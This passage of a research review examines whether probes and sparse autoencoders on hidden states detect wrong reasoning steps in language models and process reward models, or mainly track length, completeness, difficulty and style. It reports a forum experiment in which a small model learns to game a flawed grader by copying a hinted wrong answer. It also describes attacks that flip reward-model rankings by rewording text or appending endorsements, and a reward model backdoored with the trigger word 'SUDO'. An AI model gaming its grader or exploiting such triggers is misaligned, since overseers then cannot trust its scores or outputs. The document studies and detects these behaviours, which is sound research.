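The researchers used PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, to measure how well the probe finds wrong steps. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the probe flags. Random scores give a PR-AUC equal to the proportion of wrong steps, so values are comparable only within a data set. The table shows results for solutions by Qwen3-8B. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and ProofNet contains undergraduate proofs.

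| Method | MATH | GSM8K | ProofNet | Planning and general questions (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.173 | 0.061 | 0.153 | 0.368 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 0.380 | 0.405 | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| PRM of Zhang and colleagues | 0.531 | 0.702 | 0.310 | 0.595 |
| ReProbe, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.534 | 0.650 | 0.281 | 0.639 |
| ReProbe, labels from Qwen3-8B | 0.558 | 0.673 | 0.264 | 0.667 |

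On mathematics, the probe performed almost as well as a PRM with about 750 times as many parameters. On planning problems and general questions, it outperformed the PRM, although it was trained only on mathematics. This transfer suggests that the probe doesn't rely on cues specific to mathematical writing, such as the layout of equations. It could still rely on cues that occur in any subject, such as hesitant wording or unusually long steps.

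The results were less favourable to probes on long reasoning traces. Ni and colleagues treated each sentence of a trace as a step and trained new probes. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the probe averaged 0.403 on mathematics and the best PRM averaged 0.371. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the probe averaged 0.631 and the PRM of Zhang and colleagues averaged 0.748. The gap was widest on GSM8K, where the probe scored 0.535 and the PRM scored 0.930.

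DeepSeek-R1 also supplied the test labels for Qwen3-8B, so a probe could score well by imitating this judge's labelling habits. The probe trained on labels from Qwen3-8B had no such advantage and did slightly better on average, so imitation is a less likely explanation for the scores. Errors in the labels are a larger concern. In *Reasoning with Confidence*, an earlier version of the same work, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) compared the judge's labels with human labels. The two agreed on 95.3% of 17,067 steps from the data of Lightman and colleagues, but on only 87.1% of 193 ProofNet steps. Only about 6% of the GSM8K steps are wrong. If the judge mislabelled 5% of all the GSM8K steps, there would be almost as many false labels as wrong steps, although it probably makes fewer mistakes on such easy problems.

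The small transformer may also compute part of the correctness judgment itself. It can combine information from different tokens in a step, so its success doesn't show that any single hidden state encodes whether the step is correct. A linear probe that scored tokens one at a time did worse than the full probe, but so did a transformer that scored them one at a time. The drop may therefore come from scoring tokens separately rather than from linearity.

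Finally, Ni and colleagues combined PRM scores with a version of the probe that replaced hidden states with token scores and attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. Adding this probe to the PRM of Zhang and colleagues raised the PR-AUC from 0.531 to 0.573 on MATH, from 0.702 to 0.710 on GSM8K and from 0.310 to 0.327 on ProofNet. The probe probably helped because it has access to the model that wrote the step. For example, that model may have given "36" almost the same probability as the "38" it wrote, but a PRM receives only the "38".

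### Judgements in the token probabilities

Gadetsky and colleagues extracted judgements about steps from an ordinary language model without fitting a probe. They write a "+" after each step to mark it as correct and a "−" to mark it as wrong, and record the probability that the model gives to each mark. Let $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ be these probabilities after step $t$, rescaled so that they add up to 1. The score for the claim that the first error is at step $j$ is

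$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

If the claim is that the solution has no errors, the score is the sum of $\log p_t^+$ over all steps.

Suppose a solution has three steps and the model gives "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. Without the logarithms, the score for an error at step 1 is 0.1. For step 2 it is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, for step 3 it is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108, and for no error it is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.162. The four scores add up to 1, and step 2 is the most plausible location of the error.

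This method is closely related to a linear probe. In its final stage, a typical language model multiplies the last hidden state $h_t$ by a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. If $u_+$ and $u_-$ are the vectors for the two marks, then

$$p_t^+ = \sigma\big((u_+ - u_-)\cdot h_t\big)$$

This is a linear probe with weights $u_+ - u_-$. The weights come from language-model training, so they can't have picked up a confound from a labelled set of steps. The model could still have learned from ordinary text that approval tends to follow polished writing. The marks in the input also prompt the model to judge the steps, so its hidden states may lack the same information when it is only writing a solution.

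Gadetsky and colleagues got more reliable judgements by scoring several solutions in one input, but this introduced an artefact. The joint score could become very high when every solution had its supposed error at the same step, regardless of where the real errors were, because a repeated pattern of marks is easy to predict. The researchers had to correct for this before using the score.

They then trained a PRM to choose error locations with high joint scores. The PRM started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the same model that supplied the scores. The trained PRM did better than the original model's separate judgements by up to 15 percentage points on ProcessBench, which gives the position of the first wrong step in each solution.

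The training used no step labels or reference answers, and according to the paper the original model had never trained on step labels either. The PRM's ability to locate errors must therefore have come largely from what the language model already encoded. The ProcessBench result is better evidence about steps than the 80% accuracy on whole solutions, because ProcessBench requires the PRM to locate the error within a solution. It doesn't show whether the model found errors by following the mathematics or by noticing that wrong steps look different.

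### Complete and incomplete solutions

Nagilla and colleagues investigated why selected features of their SAE separated good solutions from bad ones so clearly. They had taken the 2,000 solutions from reinforcement-learning runs, with rewards ranging from −1 to 3. They called a solution good if its reward was at least 2 and bad if it was at most 0.5.

The good and bad solutions differed in form. The median good solution had 1,211 words and the median bad one had 453. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones. All the good solutions closed the block of text reserved for reasoning, compared with 83% of the bad ones.

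The AUROC of a yes-or-no cue is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two percentages. The boxed answer alone therefore gives 0.5 + 0.30/2 = 0.65. Length alone reached 0.60, and a classifier that used length, the closed block and the boxed answer reached 0.70. The TF-IDF classifier that scored 0.75 on held-out solutions reached about 0.83 in cross-validation.

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that most of the separation reflects whether a solution is complete. Their results support a somewhat weaker claim, that a large part of the separation requires no information about whether the mathematics is right. The text classifier still reached 0.83 after the researchers removed digits and everything related to the answer format, and it could hardly check a calculation from word counts without digits. Other differences in vocabulary must therefore separate the groups too, perhaps because the problems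 differ in topic or difficulty. The result for the three cues has an uncertainty of ±0.20, so these cues could be almost useless or better than the full text.

The study is small, with single training runs, and the reward is only a proxy for reasoning quality. For example, a sound derivation that runs out of space before the answer may get a low reward. The results are more useful as a warning about this kind of data than as a measurement of how much information about correctness hidden states contain.

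A limit on solution length can produce the same confound in the labels. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a model that runs the same layers four times for each token. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of its GSM8K solutions counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the solutions with a readable answer were correct. Many of the "wrong" solutions under the shorter limit were therefore unfinished, and a probe could have predicted their labels by detecting that the text broke off.

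### What hidden states add to the output

A researcher can test directly whether hidden states provide more than the visible output does. The procedure is to fit a predictor to everything available outside the model, add the hidden states, and measure the gain. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, define the gain as

$$\Delta_H = \mathrm{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \mathrm{AUROC}(S^*)$$

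where $S^*$ is the predictor without hidden states and $S^* + H$ is the predictor with them.

Their $S^*$ draws on five kinds of information: the answer itself, its surface form, its text, the prompt, and signals from the generation process, such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. They fit a classifier to each kind, then another that combines the five scores. To add the hidden states, they fit a classifier to those as well and include its score in the combination. Everything else stays the same, including the split between training and test data.

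The two tasks come from cybersecurity. One is multiple choice. In the other, a recall task, a model receives a description of an attack technique or software weakness and has to give its catalogue identifier. A recall answer counts as an error if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist.

| Model and task | Output only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
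| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

Hidden states alone predicted errors much better on recall than on multiple choice, but they added far less on recall. Their AUROC on recall was 0.94, while the text of the identifier alone predicted Qwen2.5-7B's errors with an AUROC of 0.98.

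The gains on recall are small partly because an AUROC of 0.9889 leaves only 0.0111 to gain. The hidden states closed about 14% of the remaining distance to 1 on recall for both models, compared with 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama on multiple choice. By this measure, the two tasks differ much less than the raw gains suggest.

The gain also depends on the quality of the baseline. Llama tends to explain its multiple-choice answers, but the original baseline contained only the text of the chosen option. When Li, Ma and Wang added the full response, the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 (95% interval 0.0264 to 0.0515). Part of what the hidden states had appeared to add was already in the explanation. Removing the generation signals increased the gain but made the combined predictor worse, so a large gain can mean that the baseline was weak.

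A small gain can also mean that the classifier made poor use of the hidden states. For Qwen's multiple-choice answers, replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network cut the gain from 0.0289 to 0.0045 on the same hidden states.

Kirin ran similar tests on reasoning. On GSM8K, length and token probabilities predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.731, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.797. That gain is hard to interpret because, besides the problem with unfinished solutions, the procedure cut off each text where the correct number first appeared, so where the text ended depended on the label.

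A second test, on logic puzzles, avoided this by using only the first 48 tokens of solutions that had not yet stated an answer. The probe reached 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. On 1,164 further puzzles, Kirin added simple facts about the question to the baseline. The hidden states then added about 0.05, but the interval included zero. A language model fine-tuned on the same visible tokens predicted correctness about as well as the probe, so a capable enough model could recover much of the information from the text.

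In an informal experiment posted on an internet forum, a near-perfect probe added little to a simple check of the model's answers. The author trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on arithmetic with a grader that also accepted one particular wrong answer, which the prompt displayed as a hint. The model soon learned to copy the hint. A linear probe distinguished copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998, but a one-line check of whether the answer matched the number in the prompt caught every copied answer. The task was artificial and the author trained only one model on it, so the experiment is weak evidence about subtler behaviour.

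### Attempts at the same problem

Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem removes the effect of difficulty and sharply lowers many reported results. Bulut's reconstructed probe did no better than chance at this comparison. Bulut also tested a predictor that ignores both the problem's text and the solution, and scores each solution by how often the model's other attempts at the problem succeeded. On 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, this predictor reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873. Published probes for the correctness of final answers report 0.79 to 0.95, so difficulty alone can produce scores across most of that range.

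Bulut's reconstructed probe used hidden states taken after the model had written only four tokens, when those states still largely reflected the problem statement. As the model wrote more, even the pooled AUROC fell from 0.849 to about 0.55 by the 32nd token and stayed there. The probe appears to have relied on information about the problem that faded as the solution got longer.

Bulut then subtracted each problem's average from the hidden states, leaving only differences between attempts at the same problem, and trained a probe on the result. It reached 0.556 within problems at the 32nd token. Most of the signal came from three of the 22 problems. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered almost without reasoning, so even a within-problem comparison can reflect differences in length.

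Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found much the same for AI agents that attempt programming tasks. A predictor that used only each task's failure rate had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945. But linear probes on the hidden states from early in a run averaged a within-task AUROC of only 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. A feature that directly encoded the outcome gave an AUROC of 1.000 in the same set-up, so the probing method itself worked.

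The hidden states predicted the length of the run so far with an $R^2$ of up to 0.98. A baseline using three measures of length had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe, by 0.029 to 0.093, but scored only 0.502 to 0.503 within tasks. For one of the two models, the data rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weaker signal.

The same gap appears in measures of a model's certainty. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), one such measure, the logit gap, has an AUROC of 0.801 for pairs of solutions to different questions and 0.583 for pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC is 0.799, which barely reflects the weaker same-question result.

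Probe scores still carry some information about correctness when the answers compared are to the same question. In Kirin's logic puzzles, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. The same test on GSM8K was inconclusive. SWIFT also succeeded in choosing among 64 solutions to one problem, although incomplete solutions may account for part of that success.

The timing of the measurement probably explains much of the difference. Bulut and the agent study used hidden states from early in an attempt, before most mistakes had happened, while SWIFT used those from finished solutions. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure from an agent's visible behaviour, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

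A probe for step correctness uses the hidden state after the step, when an error such as "12 × 3 = 38" is already in the text. Poor prediction of the final answer from the first few tokens is therefore not evidence that this later state lacks information about the error.

### From ordinary models to PRMs

The confounds carry over to PRMs most directly. A PRM processes the same kinds of solutions, with the same differences in length, completeness and topic, and its training may strengthen features for these properties as well as for correctness.

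Some of the positive results carry over less well to PRMs. SWIFT and ReProbe use the hidden states of the model that wrote the solution, which reflect how certain that model was of each token. A PRM usually scores text written by another model and has no access to that certainty. The method of Gadetsky and colleagues is closer to a PRM's situation because its language model judges solutions it did not write.

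The test of added value also needs a different baseline for a PRM. A PRM computes its hidden states entirely from the text, so a probe on them might not improve on a baseline that can do the mathematics, even if the PRM represents correctness perfectly. A useful baseline has access to length, wording and format but can't check the mathematics.

Fine-tuning could change the hidden states considerably even if it changes the weights very little. In the forum experiment, an earlier training run without the flawed grader changed the weights by about 0.03% on average but changed the last layer's activations by up to about 25%. Random weight changes of the same size had roughly a hundredth of that effect in the deep layers. The experiment used reinforcement learning on a tiny model, so PRM training may behave differently.

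PRM training could make correctness easier to read at the last token of a step, where the scoring head uses it, but it could also weaken information that doesn't help predict the labels. A researcher can test this by fitting the same kind of probe to the same steps in the language model before and after training. Suppose the probe's AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.90 on ordinary data but stays at 0.70 on style-matched pairs of steps from the same problem. Training would then have made surface features or difficulty more prominent, but not step correctness. If the AUROC on the matched pairs also rises, training has made correctness itself easier to read.

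A PRM trained to predict the probability that a continuation succeeds should encode problem difficulty even if its predictions are perfect, because continuations are less likely to succeed on hard problems. A probe that appears to detect step correctness in the PRM's hidden states may therefore be detecting difficulty instead.

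## Probes and sparse autoencoders inside reward models

Few researchers have examined the hidden states of a PRM. Dontsov and colleagues examined those of Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and concluded that the model relies on style when scoring reasoning traces. Their measurements make this plausible but do not establish it. Their work lacks a probe for correctness and a test in which researchers switch features off, both of which appear in studies of outcome reward models.

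### Guiding seven models with one PRM

Dontsov and colleagues started from a practical failure that arose when they used the PRM to guide seven language models through problems from three mathematics benchmarks. The models wrote solutions in steps, each ending at a blank line. At each step, the language model wrote five candidates, the PRM scored them, and the language model continued from the highest-scoring one.

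Each table cell gives a model's accuracy in a single unguided attempt, followed by its accuracy with guidance. The number in brackets is pass@4, the share of problems the model solves at least once in four unguided attempts. All values are percentages. The first three models are reasoning models, and the other four write ordinary solutions.

| Model | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
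| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 (32) | 54 → 49.4 (65) | 15 → 14.0 (24) |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 (56) | 74 → 72.8 (75) | 34 → 29.8 (39) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 → 46.1 (55) | 72 → 70.0 (78) | 15 → 14.3 (21) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 (42) | 66 → 68.8 (72) | 24 → 25.1 (33) |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 (31) | 40 → 54.6 (58) | 11 → 16.2 (22) |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 (33) | 43 → 52.2 (60) | 10 → 14.7 (20) |
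| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 (22) | 36 → 48.0 (53) | 11 → 19.5 (20) |

Guidance helped the four standard models in all 12 comparisons, by 1.1 to 14.6 points. It hurt the reasoning models in eight of nine, by 0.7 to 4.6 points. In the ninth, it raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on OlympiadBench from 24% to 41.5%. This is the largest gain in the table, and it brings the average change for reasoning models to about zero. Dontsov and colleagues write that PRMs consistently fail to improve reasoning models, but they do not discuss this exception.

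The exception is also odd because 41.5% is well above the model's pass@4 of 32%. Guidance can exceed pass@4 in principle, since the PRM chooses at every step and can assemble a solution that the model would rarely write unaided. But no other model in the table exceeded its pass@4, and this model lost accuracy on the other two benchmarks. The number could be a mistake, or the unguided attempts could have failed for an unrelated reason, such as running out of space before the answer.

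Some of the losses are small enough to be due to chance. With 500 problems and a true accuracy of 74%, a single run has a standard error of about 2 points, and Qwen3-8B lost only 1.2 points on MATH500. The paper gives no error bars. The safest reading is that the PRM did not reliably help the reasoning models.

The reasoning models also had less room to improve. Qwen3-8B solved 74% of the MATH500 problems in one attempt and 75% in at least one of four, so even a perfect choice among four finished solutions would have raised its accuracy by only one point. Mathstral-7B gained 14.6 of a possible 18 points. However, GPT-OSS-20B could have gained 6 to 8 points on every benchmark and still lost accuracy.

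Guiding a reasoning model with a PRM could hurt it even if the PRM judged mathematics well. Reasoning traces often contain self-checks such as "Wait, let me check that 12 × 3 is 36," and a PRM might score such a paragraph below a candidate that simply states the next result. Always choosing the highest-scoring candidate would then remove the self-checks that help the model catch its errors.

DeepSeekMath-7B was also trained with reinforcement learning, but without a separate thinking phase, and it benefited from guidance. Dontsov and colleagues therefore suspect that the thinking phase causes the problem. One model is weak evidence for this, but the explanation fits the PRM's training data, which stopped at the first error, whereas traces often continue past one.

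### Predicting the score layer by layer

To look for a cause, Dontsov and colleagues used the linear probes described earlier, which predict the PRM's score instead of correctness. For standard solutions, the probes' $R^2$ was near zero in the early layers and rose only in the second half of the network. For reasoning traces, it was above 0.6 from the second layer and kept rising. The researchers interpret the high early-layer $R^2$ on traces as a sign of shallow pattern matching.

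A probe on the PRM's second layer accounts for 60% of the variation in scores. The PRM can hardly have checked a derivation by that layer, so the probe is probably picking up something simpler than verification. This could include style, but also the topic, which gives some indication of difficulty. If hard problems lead to more wrong steps, even a PRM that detected every error would give them lower scores, and a probe that recognized the topic could predict part of that difference.

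The train-test split may have inflated the result for traces. The researchers set aside a sixth of each model's 12,000 steps for testing, but they do not say whether they kept steps from the same problem together. Splitting the steps at random would favour long texts. If a reasoning trace has 100 steps and a standard solution has 10, the training set would contain about 82 other steps from the same trace for each test step, but only seven or eight from the same standard solution. The 12,000 steps would also come from 120 traces, compared with 1,200 standard solutions. A probe could then learn to recognize individual traces and predict each one's average score without learning any general rule about style or correctness.

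The two curves may also differ because the scores vary by different amounts. $R^2$ compares the probe's squared error with the variance of the scores:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the scores}}$$

Suppose the probe's mean squared error is 0.02 on both kinds of text. If the scores have a variance of 0.05 on traces and 0.02 on standard solutions, $R^2$ is 0.6 on traces and 0 on standard solutions, although the probe's predictions are equally close on both. This could easily happen if the PRM gave nearly all standard steps a score close to 1. Reporting the variance or the raw error for each model would show whether this explains the difference in $R^2$.

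The values near zero are also uncertain because noise in the probes' fitted weights can lower the test $R^2$. Each probe was trained on 10,000 solution steps, and the PRM's hidden states contain 3,584 numbers. Dontsov and colleagues mention no penalty on large weights. Without one, the noise can multiply the unexplained variance by about 10,000/(10,000 − 3,584), or 1.56. If the hidden states accounted for 36% of the variation, the test $R^2$ would be about 1 − 1.56 × 0.64, which is zero. This is the worst case, because the calculation assumes that all 3,584 numbers vary independently. So the early layers may hold more information about the scores of standard solutions than the curve suggests.

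A text-only baseline would show what the early layers contribute. If a step's length and position in the trace alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.6, the second layer could produce the result by encoding little more than those two features. Dontsov and colleagues did not fit a probe to correctness labels, so their curves don't show whether the PRM's hidden states encode step correctness at any layer.

### Features that prefer reasoning traces

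The probes could not identify which properties of the text predict the score, so Dontsov and colleagues trained SAEs on 800 million tokens written by Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1. They analysed layer 15 of the PRM's 28 because earlier work on other models had found that concepts typically emerge at around that depth.

They selected features by the preference score described earlier, which is a feature's activity in traces as a share of its combined activity in both kinds of text. A feature's score had to average above 0.7 across the model and data set pairings used for selection, and exceed 0.7 in at least 80% of them. They then used a permutation test on the remaining pairings to check that the preference was larger than expected by chance.

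Of the 50 features that passed, the researchers interpreted ten as mathematical. One of these responds to equations, another to terms such as "remainder" and "perimeter", and the other eight to the way mathematical problems and arguments are phrased. The remaining 40 respond to what the researchers call superficial artefacts, such as indentation, unusual characters, runs of punctuation and patterns of capital letters.

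The 80% figure covers only 40 features, about 0.1% of the 32,768 in the dictionary for one layer, so it doesn't describe everything the PRM represents. There is also no base rate to compare it with. If 80% of all active features at layer 15 respond to formatting, these 40 are typical of the layer. Interpreting 50 randomly chosen active features in the same way would have given an estimate of the base rate.

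The boundary between formatting and mathematics is also uncertain. The features that Dontsov and colleagues classify as artefacts include ones that respond to mathematical symbols, Greek letters and special operators. A feature for square-root signs might track how a solution looks or what it is about. The researchers acknowledge that such interpretations are subjective. They give example texts for only three of the 50 features, and all three are mathematical, so readers can't check how they classified the 40.

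The selection rule is a more serious problem, because it favours style and would exclude a feature for errors. Suppose the PRM had a feature that activates on every false calculation, and 10% of steps in both kinds of text contain one. The feature's average activation would be about the same in both, so its preference would be about 0.5. It would fail the threshold of 0.7 even if the PRM's score depended on nothing else. Both kinds of text contain solutions to problems from the same benchmarks, so they differ most in wording and layout, and a search for features that separate them will mostly find those differences.

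The SAE's training data can add to the problem. Nagilla and colleagues trained their SAE on solutions filtered by reward, and they point out that training one on similar but unfiltered solutions would show whether the filtering mattered. Dontsov and colleagues trained theirs on a mix of a standard model's solutions and a reasoning model's traces, which encourages an SAE to form features for the difference in style.

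Most features in the dictionary were probably silent in both kinds of text. Dontsov and colleagues write that 99% of the features scored below 0.1 and therefore did little to separate the two kinds. But a feature that is equally active in both scores 0.5, and one that scores 0.1 is nine times as active in standard solutions. A feature that is silent in both scores 0, because of a tiny constant in the denominator. If most of the features were silent, only about 330 were left from which to select the 50. If they were active, nearly all the features in the dictionary were much more active in standard solutions, and the researchers interpreted only the small group that was not.

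Layer 15 may also be too early for features that affect the verdict. On standard solutions, where guidance works, the score becomes predictable only in the second half of the network, and layer 15 is near the start of that half. The SAE at this layer also fails to capture 27% of the variation in the hidden states, more than the SAEs at most other layers.

### Whether the score depends on formatting

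Dontsov and colleagues describe their SAE results as direct mechanistic evidence that the PRM relies on stylistic signatures. Their results show that the PRM's hidden states encode formatting, but the scoring head could ignore that information. One would expect any PRM built from a language model to encode formatting, because predicting the next token requires tracking indentation and punctuation.

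A researcher could test whether the PRM relies on the 40 features by setting them to zero while it processes a trace and measuring how much its scores change. Setting 40 other features of similar activity to zero would show how much of that change could come from any similar disturbance to the hidden state. Dontsov and colleagues did not set any of the features to zero, but they have released the SAEs, so other researchers could run the test.

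Behavioural tests give mixed evidence on whether PRMs track step correctness or surface features. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that PRM scores are largely stable under stylistic changes, while *EST-PRM* (2026) finds five PRMs, including one from the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM family, sensitive to structural changes such as redundant extra steps. Zhang and colleagues' PRM did well at finding wrong sentences in the reasoning traces that Ni and colleagues tested. A PRM that scored only formatting could have done this only if the wrong sentences were also formatted differently.

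Three findings hold despite these objections. Guidance by this PRM improved four standard models but did not reliably benefit three reasoning models. Its scores on traces appear to be more predictable from early layers than its scores on standard solutions, although the size of the difference depends on how the researchers split the data. Its middle layer also has features for the formatting that distinguishes traces. Together, these findings justify testing whether formatting drives the scores on traces. They give no reason to think that the PRM lacks information about step correctness, because the researchers did not look for that information.

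### Probes for correctness in outcome reward models

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for correctness, but in outcome reward models. Their benchmark, MRMBench, tests whether a linear classifier can predict six properties of a response from a frozen reward model's last hidden state: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Because the benchmark covers both correctness and verbosity, it allows a direct comparison between a property of content and a property of form.

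The correctness and verbosity ratings come from HelpSteer, a data set of responses to general requests. Wang and colleagues merged its five-point ratings into two classes for an easy version of each task and three classes for a hard one. The correctness classifier had 12,996 training examples and 1,038 test examples. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of three reward models on the easy version, each with a language model of the same family and size that had no reward training.

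| Model | Correctness | Verbosity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, no reward training | 58.8 | 74.2 | 88.4 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 74.5 | 82.2 | 90.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, no reward training | 62.5 | 72.0 | 85.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 74.5 | 81.2 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no reward training | 69.4 | 79.1 | 89.1 |
| GPM-Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6 | 82.2 | 91.1 |

Reward training appears to make both correctness and verbosity easier to read from the last hidden state. Wang and colleagues conclude from such results that reward models capture human preferences effectively.

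The repeated numbers cast doubt on this. Two reward models built from different language models have the same accuracy on correctness, 74.5%. Three of the models in the full results share 82.2% on verbosity, and many share 90.9% on complexity. The accuracies of different classifiers rarely match to a tenth of a point on 1,038 examples unless the classifiers always choose the same class. If 74.5% of the test responses belong to one class, a classifier that always chooses that class scores 74.5% with any reward model.

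The harmlessness results support this explanation. RM-Gemma-2B scores 54.5% on the easy version and 45.5% on the hard version, which add up to 100%. The hard version splits the harmful responses into two classes and keeps the harmless ones in one. If 54.5% of the responses are harmful, always answering "harmful" would score 54.5% on the easy version, and always answering "harmless" would score 45.5% on the hard version.

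Wang and colleagues say they merged ratings to make the classes more balanced, but they report no majority baseline. If the repeated values are that baseline, none of the 16 models in their main results beats it on correctness or verbosity. The gain of almost 16 points from Gemma-2-2B to RM-Gemma-2B would then show only that the second classifier always gave the same answer. On harmlessness, however, GPM-Llama-3.1-8B reaches 90.9%, far above 54.5%, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already reaches 80.4% without reward training.

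Wang and colleagues also try to identify which properties a reward model uses. They group the hidden states of labelled responses into clusters for each property and measure how far a new response's hidden state is from each cluster's centre. For example, they interpret a short distance to the harmlessness clusters as a sign that the score relies on harmlessness. A distance cannot show this, because two hidden states may be close together in directions that have no weight in the scoring head.

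The distances were still useful for spotting unfamiliar responses. When the researchers trained a language model and discarded responses far from every cluster, the trained model won 62.5% of its comparisons with the starting model. It won about 57% with ordinary training and 54.3% when the researchers discarded the same number of responses at random.

SAE work on outcome reward models has mostly had other aims. *SAFER* (2025) uses SAEs to find features related to safety, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model to make its scores easier to explain.

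### Switching features off

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports a kind of test that Dontsov and colleagues did not run, also on outcome reward models. The researchers took pairs of responses that a reward model had ranked correctly and altered the text until the ranking reversed, trying to leave the substance unchanged. In one method, GPT-4o repeatedly reworded the tokens that most influenced the scores. In another, they appended a warning to the better response and an endorsement, such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users," to the worse one. In a third, they inserted "SUDO" into the prompt of a reward model deliberately trained to reverse its preferences when that word appears.

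The first two methods often worked, even on strong reward models. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, rewording reversed 41% of the correct rankings on a set of conversations about harmful requests, and the appended sentences reversed 36%. The appended sentences make a claim about the response, so they are not purely stylistic, but they would not change the rankings of a reward model that assessed the response itself.

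The researchers then trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the reward models' hidden states. They switched off the 200 features at layer 12 whose activity rose most when the text was altered. As a control, they switched off 200 randomly chosen features. The table shows the percentage of reversed rankings that each intervention restored in the deliberately corrupted reward model.

| Alteration | 200 selected features off | 200 random features off |
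|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| Appended sentences | 50.4 | 27.0 |
| Trigger word | 95.1 | 14.1 |

The clearest case is the trigger word, which the researchers knew in advance controlled the ranking. Switching off the selected features removed nearly all of the word's effect, while switching off random features did little. The method can therefore identify features through which a surface cue acts. For the appended sentences, switching off the selected features restored almost twice as many rankings as switching off random ones.

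For rewording, the selected features restored 35.4% of the rankings, no better than random features did. Without that control, the result would have looked like evidence that the reward model relied on the selected features. Random features probably did so well because GPT-4o stopped rewording as soon as a ranking reversed. This left many pairs only barely reversed, so almost any disturbance could restore the original ranking. The same could happen with the 40 formatting features in the PRM, so a change in its scores after switching them off would mean little without a random control.

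Switching off the selected features reduced accuracy from 100% to between 82.5% and 95.6% on unaltered pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly. Switching off random features reduced accuracy by about the same amount, so the comparison between selected and random features is fair.

The study also shows that conclusions can depend on the tool used. A linear probe on the same corrupted model's hidden states, averaged over each response, distinguished reworded pairs from originals 49.2% of the time, no better than chance. A small neural network using the SAE features distinguished them 92.7% of the time. An SAE calculates its features from the hidden states, so the hidden states of individual tokens must have contained the information. The encoder probably extracted it before averaging obscured it. A researcher using only the linear probe might have concluded that the reward model did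 not represent the rewording.

That high accuracy partly reflects a style confound. With the Skywork reward model, a similar detector reached 94.6% accuracy on text reworded by GPT-4o but only 72.5% on text reworded by Claude. It had evidently learned some of GPT-4o's stylistic patterns along with more general signs that a ranking had reversed.

### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a probe for human step labels to a dedicated PRM while controlling for style. The paper on *reward-lens* calls mechanistic evaluation of reward models "almost non-existent", and most of it concerns outcome reward models. For example, *One Bias After Another* (2026) locates directions for known biases in these models and removes them. The closest work on steps may be *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025), in which researchers labelled reasoning steps by hand as normal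 or as reward hacking and compared SAE features between the two groups. Most other work on correctness probes, including that of Subhnil and colleagues, studies the models that write the solutions.

Researchers can run the experiment with the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, and both Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and its SAEs are public. They could take labelled steps from problems that the PRM did not train on, rewrite each right and wrong step in several styles, and fit a probe at every layer. The controls described earlier would apply, including testing the probe on separate problems and fitting the same probe to the original language model.

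The most informative steps would be those where the score and the label disagree. Suppose the PRM gives high scores to 300 wrong steps. A researcher could match them with 300 right steps with the same scores and writing styles, then apply a probe trained on other problems. Neither score nor style can separate the two groups, and an AUROC of 0.5 would mean that the probe can't either. With groups of this size, the standard error at chance is about 0.024, so an AUROC of 0.6 would be clear evidence that the hidden states contain information about correctness that the score doesn't reflect.

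If the PRM's hidden states distinguish the errors it misses from correct steps, a better scoring head might be enough to catch them. If probes find no difference, the PRM may need more training on step correctness, although a failed probe would not prove that the information is absent from the hidden states.

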